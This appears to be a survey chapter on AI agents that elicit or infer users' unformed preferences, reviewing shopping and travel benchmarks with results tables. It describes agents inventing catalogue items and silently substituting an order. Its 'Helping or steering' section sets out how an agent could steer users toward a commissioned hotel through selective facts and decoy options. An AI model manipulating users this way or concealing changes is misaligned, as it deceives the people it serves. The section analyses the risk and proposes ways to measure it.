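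The value-of-information formula can handle part of this problem. A traveller who has never thought about noise may answer the hotel question more or less at random, which makes the question worthless. If seeing two rooms first made the answer 90% reliable, the same question would be worth 14.6 points. But this calculation still assumes that the traveller has a right answer to find. If a user shows one preference when naming a price and another when choosing, regret has no single value, because it depends on what the user "really" wants.

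### Questions, examples and explanations

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, June 2026) proposes a model of users who are still learning what to want. Its example is someone buying hiking boots for the first time. This person can tell the agent their size, budget and favourite colour, but doesn't know that boots run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs on the sole affects which terrain is safe. Asking "What lug depth do you prefer?" won't help. Even if the agent recommends the ideal pair, a buyer who has no view on width can't reliably tell it apart from similar boots.

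The model borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature, according to what a consumer needs before they can judge them:

| Kind of feature | What the user needs to form a preference | Example | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | Price, size | Ask a question, show examples or explain |
| Experience | To see real options | A style the user recognises on sight | Show examples |
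| Credence | Knowledge of the subject | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain |

Economists traditionally put each feature in the same category for everyone. Saracay and colleagues let the categories vary from person to person, so that lug depth can be a credence feature for a beginner and a search feature for an experienced hiker.

Formally, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all features and $S_t$ the features on which the user has a preference at turn $t$. Most earlier tests assume that $S_t = \mathcal{F}$ from the start. Here $S_t$ begins small, and after each message from the agent it becomes

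$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{the message covers } f \text{ in a way that suits its kind}\}$$

At the end, the user judges the recommendations only by the features in the final set.

Each simulated user has a target item from the beginning and prefers whatever value the target has for each feature. The user becomes more aware of these preferences, but the agent cannot change them. This is closer to discovering preferences than to constructing them, although the researchers describe it as construction.

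To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone requested help with at least one feature; 56% requested only examples or only explanations, and 44% requested both. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone.

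The study supports the idea that people need different kinds of help, but it is weaker evidence that the help worked. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference and didn't check whether it lasted or led to a better sweater. They also had no group that was simply asked the same question again, so some participants might have come up with an answer without the help. The researchers recruited participants by word of mouth, and most were probably under 30.

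### A test with shoppers who are still learning

Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark called COSHOP around this model. It has 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each is based on a real customer or reviewer, and the target is an item that person bought or rated highly. For clothes, the shopper starts with preferences on about 4 of the roughly 37 features that apply to the target.

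A run has four stages:

1. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns. It can retrieve 50 items from the catalogue, ask 20 questions and show ten different items.
2. It searches on its own, with up to 250 further retrievals.
3. It writes a report recommending five items.
4. The shopper picks one of them, using only the preferences formed by then.

The main measure is team accuracy, the share of runs in which the shopper picks the target. A run succeeds only if the agent finds the item and the shopper recognises it.

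Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 94.3% of the time on average when it received all the preferences at the start, but its team accuracy with the learning shoppers was 27.6%.

| Model | Preferences formed, average | Team accuracy: clothes | Team accuracy: films | Team accuracy: books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44% | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 26% | 23% | 8% |
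| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 33% | 15% | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini, the oldest of the five, did best on average. It used all its turns to talk with the shopper and then searched relatively little. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and then searched heavily, but a long search can't make up for a vague description of the target.

Unformed preferences explain only part of the fall in accuracy. In another condition, shoppers could answer a question about any feature, but GPT-5.2 still reached only 57.0% because it had to learn dozens of preferences in five turns. It scored 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations, so that requirement accounts for about 29 points of the fall for this model.

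### Why the shoppers learned so little

None of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features, even though their instructions included a summary of the theory, so preferences that depended on an explanation never formed. The models asked many questions, but GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something shoppers had already said clearly. One shopper wanted a film with "a strong adult female lead", and GPT-5.2 asked how strict that requirement was.

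All the models showed examples, but they often wasted them. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented items that weren't in the catalogue in 47% of its conversations, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 31%. They corrected themselves when the simulated shopper told them to check, but they had already lost a chance to show the shopper something real. In other cases the item existed, but the model described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the shopper asked for more detail about an item and got nothing new.

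The final reports also left out features or misstated them. In fashion, GPT-5.2's report included the target 65% of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56% of the time. When the researchers replaced the reports with complete descriptions, team accuracy rose considerably for gpt-oss-120b and slightly for two other models. It rose again when they also gave the shopper the full set of preferences. Shoppers who had both picked the target more often than the agents had ranked it first, so an agent may do better to inform users than to pick for them.

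Saracay and colleagues then replaced the agents' descriptions during the conversation with automatically generated ones that mentioned every feature in the catalogue. With GPT-4.1 mini, shoppers formed 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. The improvement shows how much the agents had been leaving out, but it probably overstates how much longer descriptions would help people. A simulated shopper can form a preference about a feature after one mention, however long the list, whereas a person given dozens of attributes for each of ten jumpers would probably stop reading.

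The benchmark's classification of features is also rough. It treats a feature as easy for shoppers to state if their past purchases favour it, and as needing an explanation if they have rarely chosen it or it is rare in the catalogue. This rule makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 readers, although people can have a favourite author without a technical explanation. The program that matched agents' questions to features was right only 74% of the time, so some good questions may have earned no credit. But neither problem explains why the agents invented items or repeated themselves.

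### Treating the request as a hypothesis

People who haven't seen the options can also ask for something too specific. A traveller might request restaurants rated at least 3.8, but gladly accept a lower-rated one that costs less than half as much. The traveller can't say in advance how much lower the rating could be, because that depends on which restaurants are available. Some plan does satisfy the request, so the agent can find one without learning that the request has excluded better ones. In the impossible car requests in Kurmaz's test, by contrast, no car met all the constraints.

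In November 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, proposed that agents treat the request as a hypothesis and test it against the user's reactions to concrete plans. In their ReSHAPE task, the agent revises the conditions in the request before a separate planner looks for a plan. Besides loosening or tightening a condition $c_i$, it can write a trade-off in the form

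$$c_i \lor (c_i^- \land c_j)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", $c_i^-$ is a weaker version of $c_i$, and $c_j$ is a condition on something else. For example, the agent could keep the minimum rating of 3.8 but accept 3.3 when the average meal costs less than $30. Simply lowering the minimum to 3.3 would also let in restaurants that are both worse and expensive.

A simulated user has a hidden utility $U(p)$ for each plan $p$. The user accepts any plan that is at least nearly as good as the best one allowed by the original request, unless it violates one condition that the user treats as a deal-breaker. Let $\tau$ be the lowest acceptable utility, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of acceptable plans and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of plans that the revised conditions allow. Two measures compare these sets:

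$$\text{recall} = \frac{w(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{A})}{w(\mathcal{A})}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{w(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{A})}{w(\mathcal{S})}$$

Recall is low when the conditions exclude plans the user would accept, and precision is low when they allow plans the user would reject. The function $w$ adds up how far each plan's utility is from $\tau$, so plans the user is nearly indifferent about count for little. F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is high only if both are high.

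Zhang and colleagues adapted 88 travel and 87 shopping requests from existing tests, so that each one excluded a trade-off the user would welcome. They checked a simulated user's judgements against those of 20 people. Each agent could get feedback up to ten times, by asking a question or showing a plan. The table gives the travel results. For the last four rows, the researchers restricted Gemini 3.6 Flash to one way of revising the request.

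| | Precision | Recall | F1 | User accepts the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12% |
| One correct trade-off added | 26.5 | 53.8 | 21.5 | 55% |
| Agent with the highest F1 (Kimi K3) | 25.9 | 31.6 | 14.0 | 44% |
| Asks about preferences | 14.7 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 22% |
| Checks plans without the user | 6.9 | 22.9 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Shows one excluded plan at a time | 14.2 | 43.6 | 15.0 | 35% |
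| Shows pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 14.6 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 26% |

Adding the one correct trade-off made the planner 4.6 times as likely to find a plan that the user accepted. Agents that could revise the request freely allowed at most 32% of the acceptable plans by weight, compared with 54% with the correct trade-off. In shopping, they allowed at most 13%, compared with 53%. The agents spent three quarters of their actions asking questions or checking plans on their own, and only a tenth showing the user a plan.

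Showing excluded plans one at a time gave an F1 score 9.7 points higher (uncertainty range 5 to 15) than asking, with the same model and the same amount of feedback. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 11.2 points.

### Ten questions or ten plans

In one of the travel requests, for example, two people want to go from Newark to Savannah for three days on a budget of $1,400, and they ask for restaurants that list no more than two cuisines on average. Only three of the 23 restaurants list two or fewer. The simulated user cares most about cheap meals and not much about the number of cuisines, but the request doesn't mention meal prices. The request allows seven of the 51,915 acceptable plans.

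The agent that could only ask used up its ten questions and changed nothing. When it asked about cuisines, the user replied that they generally preferred less variety. This was true, but it left out that they would accept more variety to get cheaper food.

The agent that showed plans first proposed flying instead of driving, which went over budget, and the user rejected the plan. Its second plan included restaurants with three cuisines on average, and the user accepted it. After ten plans, the agent had raised the cuisine limit to four and the budget to $1,538. The revised conditions allowed 19,301 acceptable plans and about 28,000 that the user would have rejected. The planner then found a plan for $1,514 that the user accepted. The agent never worked out that meal prices were the reason, and loosened the two limits until enough acceptable plans met them.

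The asking agent was at a disadvantage, however, because the rules let it ask only which direction the user preferred on a single attribute, or whether that attribute mattered. It couldn't ask "Would you accept more varied restaurants if the meals were much cheaper?" The experiment therefore shows that reactions to plans are more useful than answers to simple questions about one attribute, but not that they are more useful than answers to a good question about a trade-off. A user who hasn't seen the prices may find that question hard to answer too.

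A higher F1 score also didn't always lead to better plans, because a planner needs only one good plan. When Gemini 3.6 Flash could choose its own approach, its F1 was only 8 to 9, but users accepted 31% to 36% of its plans, about the same as the 35% they accepted when it showed excluded plans. After about four pieces of feedback, allowing more acceptable plans no longer helped, and the unacceptable ones that came with them misled the planner. An agent should probably use its first few pieces of feedback to find out what the request wrongly excludes, and the rest to rule out plans the user would dislike.

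Testing trade-offs directly should achieve both, but only if the agent picks the right trade-off. The agent that showed pairs ended up with a meaningful trade-off in 28 of 88 cases. In the Savannah example, it set the extra cuisines against better ratings, which this user hardly cared about, rather than against lower prices.

### Training a model to help people find out

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains models to help users whose wishes are still vague. In one example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, but the user doesn't know why and asks for "maybe a unique tone". The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. The user realises only after several more attempts that they want something personal but emotionally restrained.

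The training method represents a simulated user's wishes as a tree that runs from general to specific. A user who wants a poem about an animal might discover that it should be a pet, and then that it should be a cat. The user can state only the wishes discovered so far, so a user who has discovered only "pet" can't answer "What kind of pet?" A poem about a cat, or a question that mentions cats, reveals the next wish. A few near misses with the wrong animal can also help the user narrow the choice. The model earns one point for each newly discovered wish and loses up to one point for an overlong response.

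Kim and colleagues trained the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on simulated conversations about stories, articles and drawings. They scored each model by the share of wishes it uncovered, leaving out those that every model or no model found. In story writing, training raised Qwen's score from 35.2% to 45.2%, while instructions alone raised it to 39.0%. The best trained version of Llama rose from 38.2% to 42.4% on stories but did not improve on articles. CollabLLM, an earlier version of Llama trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, did slightly worse than the original model on all three tasks.

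The original Qwen model almost always revised a single draft, while the trained model learned to alternate between offering several options and developing one of them. Training only on examples of good conversations made the model keep offering new options when it should have settled on one. A version of Llama trained only on stories also did better on travel plans and other new tasks, scoring 54.6% on average against 48.8% for the best untrained version.

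The researchers then tested their method with 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the original with special instructions. If the groups were the same size, these figures are 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained model's lead over the original could be one person. Its clearer advantage was in satisfying people sooner, with higher ratings by the third turn. Some users found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it had removed an idea they only wanted adjusted.

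Kim and colleagues also read all 75 conversations and found only four in which someone truly reversed a preference. This supports their assumption that wishes mostly become more specific during a conversation. But it doesn't show that people would have arrived at the same wishes if the model had shown them different drafts.

### Helping or steering?

An agent influences which preferences a user forms when it chooses which examples and explanations to show. Suppose hotel B pays the agent's operator a commission. The agent could explain how badly traffic noise affects sleep, say little about price, and show B next to an equally quiet hotel that costs more. The last tactic uses the asymmetric dominance effect, in which an option becomes more attractive when people see it beside one that is clearly worse. Hoeffler and Ariely list this effect among the evidence that context shapes preferences.

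Everything the agent said could be true, and the user might sincerely reply that quiet matters most. The booking would then count as grounded because it rests on accurate search results and a stated preference. So groundedness alone doesn't protect a user whose preference came from which facts the agent chose to mention.

Fischhoff's later chapter *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006) notes that people work out what they want from cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. Counsellors and advertisers can both use knowledge of how preferences form. Fischhoff argues that people are more likely to learn what they want if they understand what is influencing them. A booking agent could therefore tell the user why it mentioned noise, what it left out, and whether anyone pays it for the booking.

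Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over users who start without any direction. They recommend working in small steps and asking for the user's input before producing a complete result, because people find it hard to move away from something that looks finished. An agent planning a trip could show two rough itineraries before it fills in every hotel and restaurant.

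Real trade-offs may also help, since Hoeffler and Ariely found that making them leads to more stable preferences. But even a stable preference might have been different with another adviser, and an agent that picks the first few comparisons could lead the user to settle on one that suits the operator. Slovic's casino experiment suggests that the agent can also check a preference by asking about it in two ways, for instance by asking how much a quiet room is worth to the user and later offering a choice between two rooms. If the answers disagree, the preference probably isn't settled enough to justify a booking that can't be cancelled.

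None of these experiments measured steering. COSHOP and ReSHAPE give each simulated user fixed tastes, so an agent that pushes the wrong item loses points, but a real shopper has no hidden target to compare with the purchase. In *DiscoverLLM*, the simulated user can adopt only wishes that are already in the tree, so training on it can't reward a model for planting new ones. A company that instead rewarded its model for every preference a real customer expressed could reward it for planting preferences. User satisfaction isn't a reliable test for steering either. One participant in the writing study said the model "anticipated what I was thinking", but someone might say the same after adopting the model's idea.

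Researchers could measure steering by randomly varying what the agent mentions first. Some travellers would hear about noise before price and others about price before noise, with the same hotels available to both groups. If the first group booked quiet hotels much more often, the order would have caused the difference. This comparison would work even if nobody knew what the travellers wanted.

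## Can past behaviour replace a question?

An agent that has worked for a user before can consult a record of earlier bookings, purchases and conversations, which may save the user a question. Sometimes the record contains the answer, as with the stored route preferences in *CAR-bench*. If the user never stated the preference, the agent has to infer it from what the user did.

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who asks for a flight without naming a class. This user has previously booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car, but has never booked a flight through the agent, so the agent can't look up a preferred class. It has to infer from the earlier choices that the user likes to save money, and therefore choose economy.

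### Testing a guess against the record

Yoon and colleagues built a benchmark, MPT, with 4,695 requests and 459 histories that average 15 sessions each. The histories show preferences such as low prices, saving energy or booking for one person. In 1,375 requests, the missing value recurs in the history, so the agent can reuse it. In 1,944, it appears once, possibly by accident, so the agent needs supporting evidence from the user's other choices. In the remaining 1,376, it never appears, as in the economy ticket example.

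Their method, PREFINE, keeps a short written description of the user and updates it after each session:

1. A language model proposes a new description, based on the old one and the latest session.
2. The model then checks the proposal against the whole record. It asks whether the evidence supports the description, whether it is general enough, whether it could guide a choice, and whether it is consistent over time.
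3. If the proposal fails, the model revises it in light of the objections, up to five times. Only a description that passes replaces the old one.

In one example, the user rents a compact car and the model proposes the preference "prefers compact cars". This fails the check because it rests on one session and only repeats the choice. The revised version, "prefers budget-friendly options", fits all seven sessions so far and later leads the agent to book economy.

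The table shows average F1 scores (out of 100) for five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on requests that gave no other details. The score falls when the agent omits a value or fills in a wrong one.

| What the model receives | Value recurs | Value appears once | Value never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Five most similar remarks | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
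| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| User profile (LangMem) | 44.6 | 43.0 | 16.5 |
| Linked notes (A-MEM) | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

The check accounts for most of PREFINE's advantage. In a comparison using three of the models, descriptions revised five times without the check scored 13.4 on these requests, against 57.9 with it.

Even so, PREFINE scored only 32.3 when the value never appeared, and that result depends on which model writes the descriptions. GPT-OSS-20B wrote the ones used for the table. When Gemma 4 12B wrote them instead, three of the five models did worse on these tasks than they did with the whole history. The check can also be lenient; in another example, it accepted "User accepts modest options rather than top-tier ones" after a single film search.

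Inferring a preference is also easier in the benchmark than it would be in real life, because the choices that support the preference always outnumber those that conflict with it, and the researchers assembled many of the users from unrelated conversations that suggested the same preference.

### Clicks, favourites and bookings

In *Behavior2Trip*, Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026) estimated how many fewer questions an agent needs to ask when it has a record of the user's behaviour. They built 11,400 travel-planning tasks, with an average of 40 earlier clicks, favourites and bookings per task. A language model playing the traveller generated these actions, following patterns from the logs of a large Chinese travel platform.

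The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to plan trips from such records. A record helped the model as much as about two rounds of clarification on easy tasks, three on medium tasks and five on hard ones. This comparison favours the record, because the model had trained on tasks that included one. Even with a record, the model's plans met every requirement in only about 5% of tasks, and without one almost none did.

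GPT-4.1 passed 0.5% of the hard tasks. Plans also had to meet common-sense requirements, and GPT-4.1 met all of those in only 3.1% of hard tasks, so the pass rate doesn't measure inference alone. Its result on easy tasks is a better measure of inference. Those travellers had one kind of preference and no stray clicks, yet GPT-4.1 satisfied only 17.7% of the preference requirements.

In *Behavior2Trip*, clicks can mislead, but every favourite and booking matches the traveller's preferences. Real records are harder to interpret, because a traveller might book for a colleague or take the last room in town. Purchase history helped little in COSHOP, the shopping test by Saracay and colleagues.

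### Details that the history doesn't contain

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents recognise which details they cannot infer from a user's past behaviour. The benchmark has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone. The agent receives 3,051 past events for a fictional user, Jordan Avery, and can question a simulated Jordan. Every missing detail either can be inferred from this history or is known only to Jordan. If Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations, but only Jordan knows the time and the number of guests.

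The two benchmarks treat party size differently. Yoon and colleagues count booking for one as a lasting preference that an agent can apply to new requests, while Ning and colleagues treat the number of guests as a fact about the occasion. Ning and colleagues' approach seems safer for a dinner reservation, since someone who usually eats alone may be meeting friends.

| Model | Tasks fully correct | Inferable details correct | User-only details correct | User-only details asked about | Share of requests that were necessary |
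|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 76% | 51% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 74% | 42% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 69% | 40% | 24% | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 73% | 39% | 16% | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32% | 68% | 33% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 68% | 21% | 11% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26% | 62% | 29% | 21% | 71% |

All seven agents inferred most of the inferable details correctly but failed to ask about more than half of the details that only Jordan knew. They got between 49% and 79% of those details wrong. Where possible, the researchers chose answers that differed from the app's default settings, so these figures probably overstate how often a guess would be wrong in everyday use.

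Ning and colleagues examined the failed runs of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B by hand. Between 84% and 89% of those runs contained at least one mistake about what Jordan wanted. Sometimes the agent never noticed that Jordan had left a detail unspecified. When Jordan wanted a round trip for "a few days coming up", one agent kept the dates the app had filled in. In other cases the agent noticed the gap and guessed. For example, one agent booked a ride for Jordan "with friends" in a car that was one seat short.

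Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events from the user's history raised its score on inferable details from 35% to 63%, and adding the rest of the history didn't improve it. But as the agent received more history, the share of details it asked about, among those only the user could provide, fell from 34% to 21%. A long record seems to have made the agent less likely to ask even when the record didn't contain the answer.

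Requiring Sonnet 5 to list its questions before it started raised its task completion from 39% to 54%, and it asked about 85% of the user-only details. The reported percentages imply that it made 178 more requests and learned about 67 more of these details, or roughly 2.7 requests for each one. If a request subtracts five points, as in the hotel example, the extra requests are worthwhile when missing a detail would lose the user more than about 13 points, as booking a table for two when five people are coming probably would.

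Ning and colleagues also revised the history wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed. Their agents therefore never had to handle such evidence, which is probably common on real phones.

### Habits that no longer apply

Some *iPrefBench* tasks test whether an agent can set aside a user's habit. In 11 of them, the current instruction contradicts the habit, for instance when someone who normally takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium car for a special trip. The agent should follow the instruction without concluding that the user now prefers premium cars.

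In another 10 tasks, the user's habit has changed. In one, an agent was asked to record Jordan's "usual morning workout". It found many morning runs in the history and started recording a run, although Jordan had switched to cycling over the past month. In both groups, agents scored lower on personal details than overall, but with so few tasks, the size of the gap is uncertain.

In 13 further tasks, the user's preferred option is unavailable, and the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual. They seem to respond more readily to an obstacle on the screen than to a change in the user's habits. Even then, one agent reordered Jordan's cream tumbler in rose quartz, though Jordan would have accepted black, and didn't mention the change.

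Stored facts can go out of date in the same way. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes agents that book a user's former "usual airline" even when the current conversation contains the right one. As a remedy, *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each belief about the user with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and whether it is active, replaced or withdrawn. For example, an oat-milk order marked as applying to one delivery then doesn't affect the next.

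Lu and colleagues tested this on *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which users' preferences appear, disappear and change over time. Their system averaged a reward of 0.33 with a Qwen agent and 0.36 with a DeepSeek agent, compared with 0.31 and 0.32 for the best rival memory system. Without the labels, it averaged 0.33 with both agents, so the labels made little difference with Qwen and a modest one with DeepSeek.

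### How many past choices are enough?

The hotel example shows when an agent can rely on inference. Suppose the agent finds earlier bookings in which the user chose freely between a cheap, noisy hotel and a more expensive, quiet one. Travellers who care most about price choose the cheap hotel 80% of the time, and those who care most about quiet choose it 20% of the time. The agent starts with a probability of 0.6 that price matters most to this user. One cheap booking raises it to 0.86, and a second raises it to 0.96.

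If $p$ is the probability that the inference is right, $L$ is what the user loses if it is wrong, and $c$ is the cost of a question that would settle the matter, the agent should act without asking when

$$(1 - p)\,L < c$$

Booking hotel A for a user who wants quiet scores 60 points less than booking hotel B, and asking a question subtracts 5 points. The agent should therefore book A without asking only if $p$, the probability that the user prefers the cheap hotel, exceeds 0.917. After one past booking of the cheap hotel, the expected loss from booking A is 8.6 points, so the agent should ask. After two, the expected loss is 2.4 points, so the agent can book A without asking. Two past bookings of the quiet hotel would likewise justify booking B.

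This holds only if the user made those choices under similar conditions. If the bookings were for business trips and the employer set a price limit, perhaps 90% of price-minded travellers and 80% of the others would have booked the cheap hotel. Each booking is then very weak evidence that the user is price-minded, and the agent would need 17 bookings instead of two. Repeated stays at one hotel may also reflect a single decision, in which case the agent shouldn't count them separately.

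*PersEvalBench* (2026) gives an example of a past choice taken out of context. A parent planning a child's birthday says budget is not a concern, but the assistant keeps the party cheap because the parent once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) adds that a user's own tastes may not apply to other people or to a shared decision. A traveller's habit of booking cheap rooms is weak evidence of what their parents would like.

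The number of choices needed also depends on the stakes. For a ten-night stay, with every loss ten times as large, the agent needs four cheap bookings instead of two. If the user will see the booking and can correct it at a loss of only 10 points, the original 0.6 is already enough. The loss from asking a question also varies, since some users dislike frequent confirmations. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this preference among those an agent should infer.

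Past bookings can't make the agent certain, because the user's priorities may have changed. If there is a 10% chance that they have reversed since the last booking, no number of consistent older bookings can raise $p$ above 0.9. The expected loss is then at least 6 points, so the agent should ask.

Past behaviour is evidence of what the user wants, but not of what the agent may do without asking. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that an agent can gradually come to treat a preference for fast checkout as permission to skip confirming a purchase. A user who has chosen cheap hotels on every trip has given the agent a good reason to propose hotel A, but has not necessarily agreed to let it pay.

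## How well do current agents satisfy preferences the user has not stated?

When neither the request nor the user's history contains a preference, the agent has to learn it through conversation and then find an option that fits. Researchers have tested this mainly in travel and shopping, with success rates ranging from about 20% to over 80%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how the tests define success.

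### Hidden preferences in travel planning

*UserBench*, released in July 2025, was one of the first tests to directly measure how well agents satisfy unstated preferences. Its tasks are trips that involve some combination of flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. For each part of a trip, the simulated traveller has two to four hidden preferences, such as a direct flight or a king-size bed, and only hints at them. A correctly specified search typically returns ten options that violate at least one preference, five "noise" options, such as a flight to the wrong city, and only three or four that satisfy every preference.

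For each part of the trip, the agent scores 1 for the best option, 0.8 for any other correct option, and 0 for anything else. The best option meets every preference at the best price. In one version of the test, the agent can submit several options and keeps the highest score for each part. Qian and colleagues give the example of an agent whose options score 1.0 and 0.8 for one part, and 0.0, 0.8 and 0.0 for another. Its final score is $(1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9$. In the main version, only the first option for each part counts, so the same agent would score $(1.0 + 0.0)/2 = 0.5$.

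The table gives results for seven of the eleven models. "Correct" is the share of trip parts for which the agent submitted an option that met every preference, and "drawn out" is the share of all hidden preferences that the agent uncovered with its own questions.

| Model | One choice: correct | One choice: drawn out | Several choices: correct | Several choices: drawn out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 24% | 73% | 13% |
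| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 24% | 69% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | 26% | 62% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22% | 19% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 13% | 37% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 11% | 19% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 11% | 32% | 12% |

Qian and colleagues say in their summary that models fully matched the user's wishes about 20% of the time. The closest figure in their results is 22%, the average share of a trip's bookings that models chose correctly. The 20% therefore seems to describe single bookings, and models would get every booking in a trip right less often than that.

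The agents were much better at using the search tool than at questioning the traveller. With several choices, 80% to 88% of the three leading models' searches were valid, but only about 40% of their messages touched on a real preference. With one choice, 74% to 82% of searches and 24% to 29% of messages met these standards. Valid searches alone didn't lead to good choices, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest share of valid searches in the main version but the lowest score.

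### Why several guesses raised the scores

The average score was 0.40 when agents could submit several options and 0.22 when they could submit only one. Agents that could submit several options didn't generally understand the traveller better. With several options, GPT-4o doubled its share of correct bookings but drew out about half as many preferences.

An agent can raise its *UserBench* score just by making more guesses, because the scoring program picks the best item from the agent's list. Suppose a search returns 13 relevant options, three of them correct. One random pick is correct 23% of the time, while three different random picks include a correct option 58% of the time. A shortlist can still help a real traveller who can recognise the right flight on it, but the score doesn't measure whether the traveller could have done so.

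Guessing doesn't fully explain the low scores on *UserBench* either. In the main version, eight of the eleven models were correct less often than the 23% expected from picking at random among the relevant options. When the researchers removed half of the wrong options, GPT-4o's score rose only from 0.34 to 0.36, although the chance of a correct random pick would have risen from 23% to 38%. Some of the lost points probably come from runs in which the agent never got a usable list of options or didn't submit an answer within the 20-turn limit. The researchers also set the search tool to return corrupted results some of the time. The scores therefore reflect more than how well the agents understand preferences.

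Scores fell as the number of preferences for each part of the trip increased. The scoring rule makes this likely, because one missed preference can spoil a whole booking. If an agent learns each preference half the time, it will know every preference in 25% of bookings that have two, and in about 6% of bookings that have four.

Newer models have the same difficulty with unstated wishes. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks in which users state some requirements and imply others. Average accuracy was 52% with at most one implied requirement, 36% with two, and 27% with three or more. GPT-5.4 did better than average but fell just as steeply, from 59% to 31%. Accuracy did not fall in this way as the total number of criteria rose, and it was lowest on the tasks with the fewest criteria.

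In that test, GPT-5.4 asked the user 3.8 questions and ran 7.1 searches per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked 0.3 questions and ran 16.8 searches.

### Flexible, impossible and late preferences

*ACCORD*, from August 2026, is the closest thing to a follow-up on the same tasks. Half of its 200 scenarios are *UserBench* trips with new kinds of preference added, and the other half take place in a simulated shop with over a million products. The preferences are of four kinds:

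- **Withheld:** The user has the preference from the start but mentions it only when asked, such as a shoe size.
- **Flexible:** The preference is soft, so an option that doesn't meet it still earns part of the score.
- **Unachievable:** No option meets the preference. The user has a fallback, but mentions it only after the agent reports the problem.
- **Triggered:** The user forms the preference only when the agent brings up the feature. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates may want them after the agent describes a shoe that has them.

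One shopper wants strawberry protein powder, would settle for vanilla, and will care about getting a 19-serving tub only if the agent mentions that size. An agent that asks "Any other preferences?" won't learn about the size preference.

The score for a purchase or booking is the average of its scores on each preference, which range from 0 to 1. An outcome is perfect if it fully satisfies every preference. The table shows results with an ordinary prompt. The scores for each kind of preference cover only the runs that the agent finished.

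| | Withheld | Unachievable | Triggered | Perfect outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 17% |
| **Travel** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 21% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 6% |
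| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 4% |

The table leaves out flexible preferences, on which the models scored 0.78 to 0.95. Partial credit inflates those scores. In the travel scenarios, an agent that misses a flexible preference still receives between 0.3 and 0.7, so one that missed all of them would score around 0.5.

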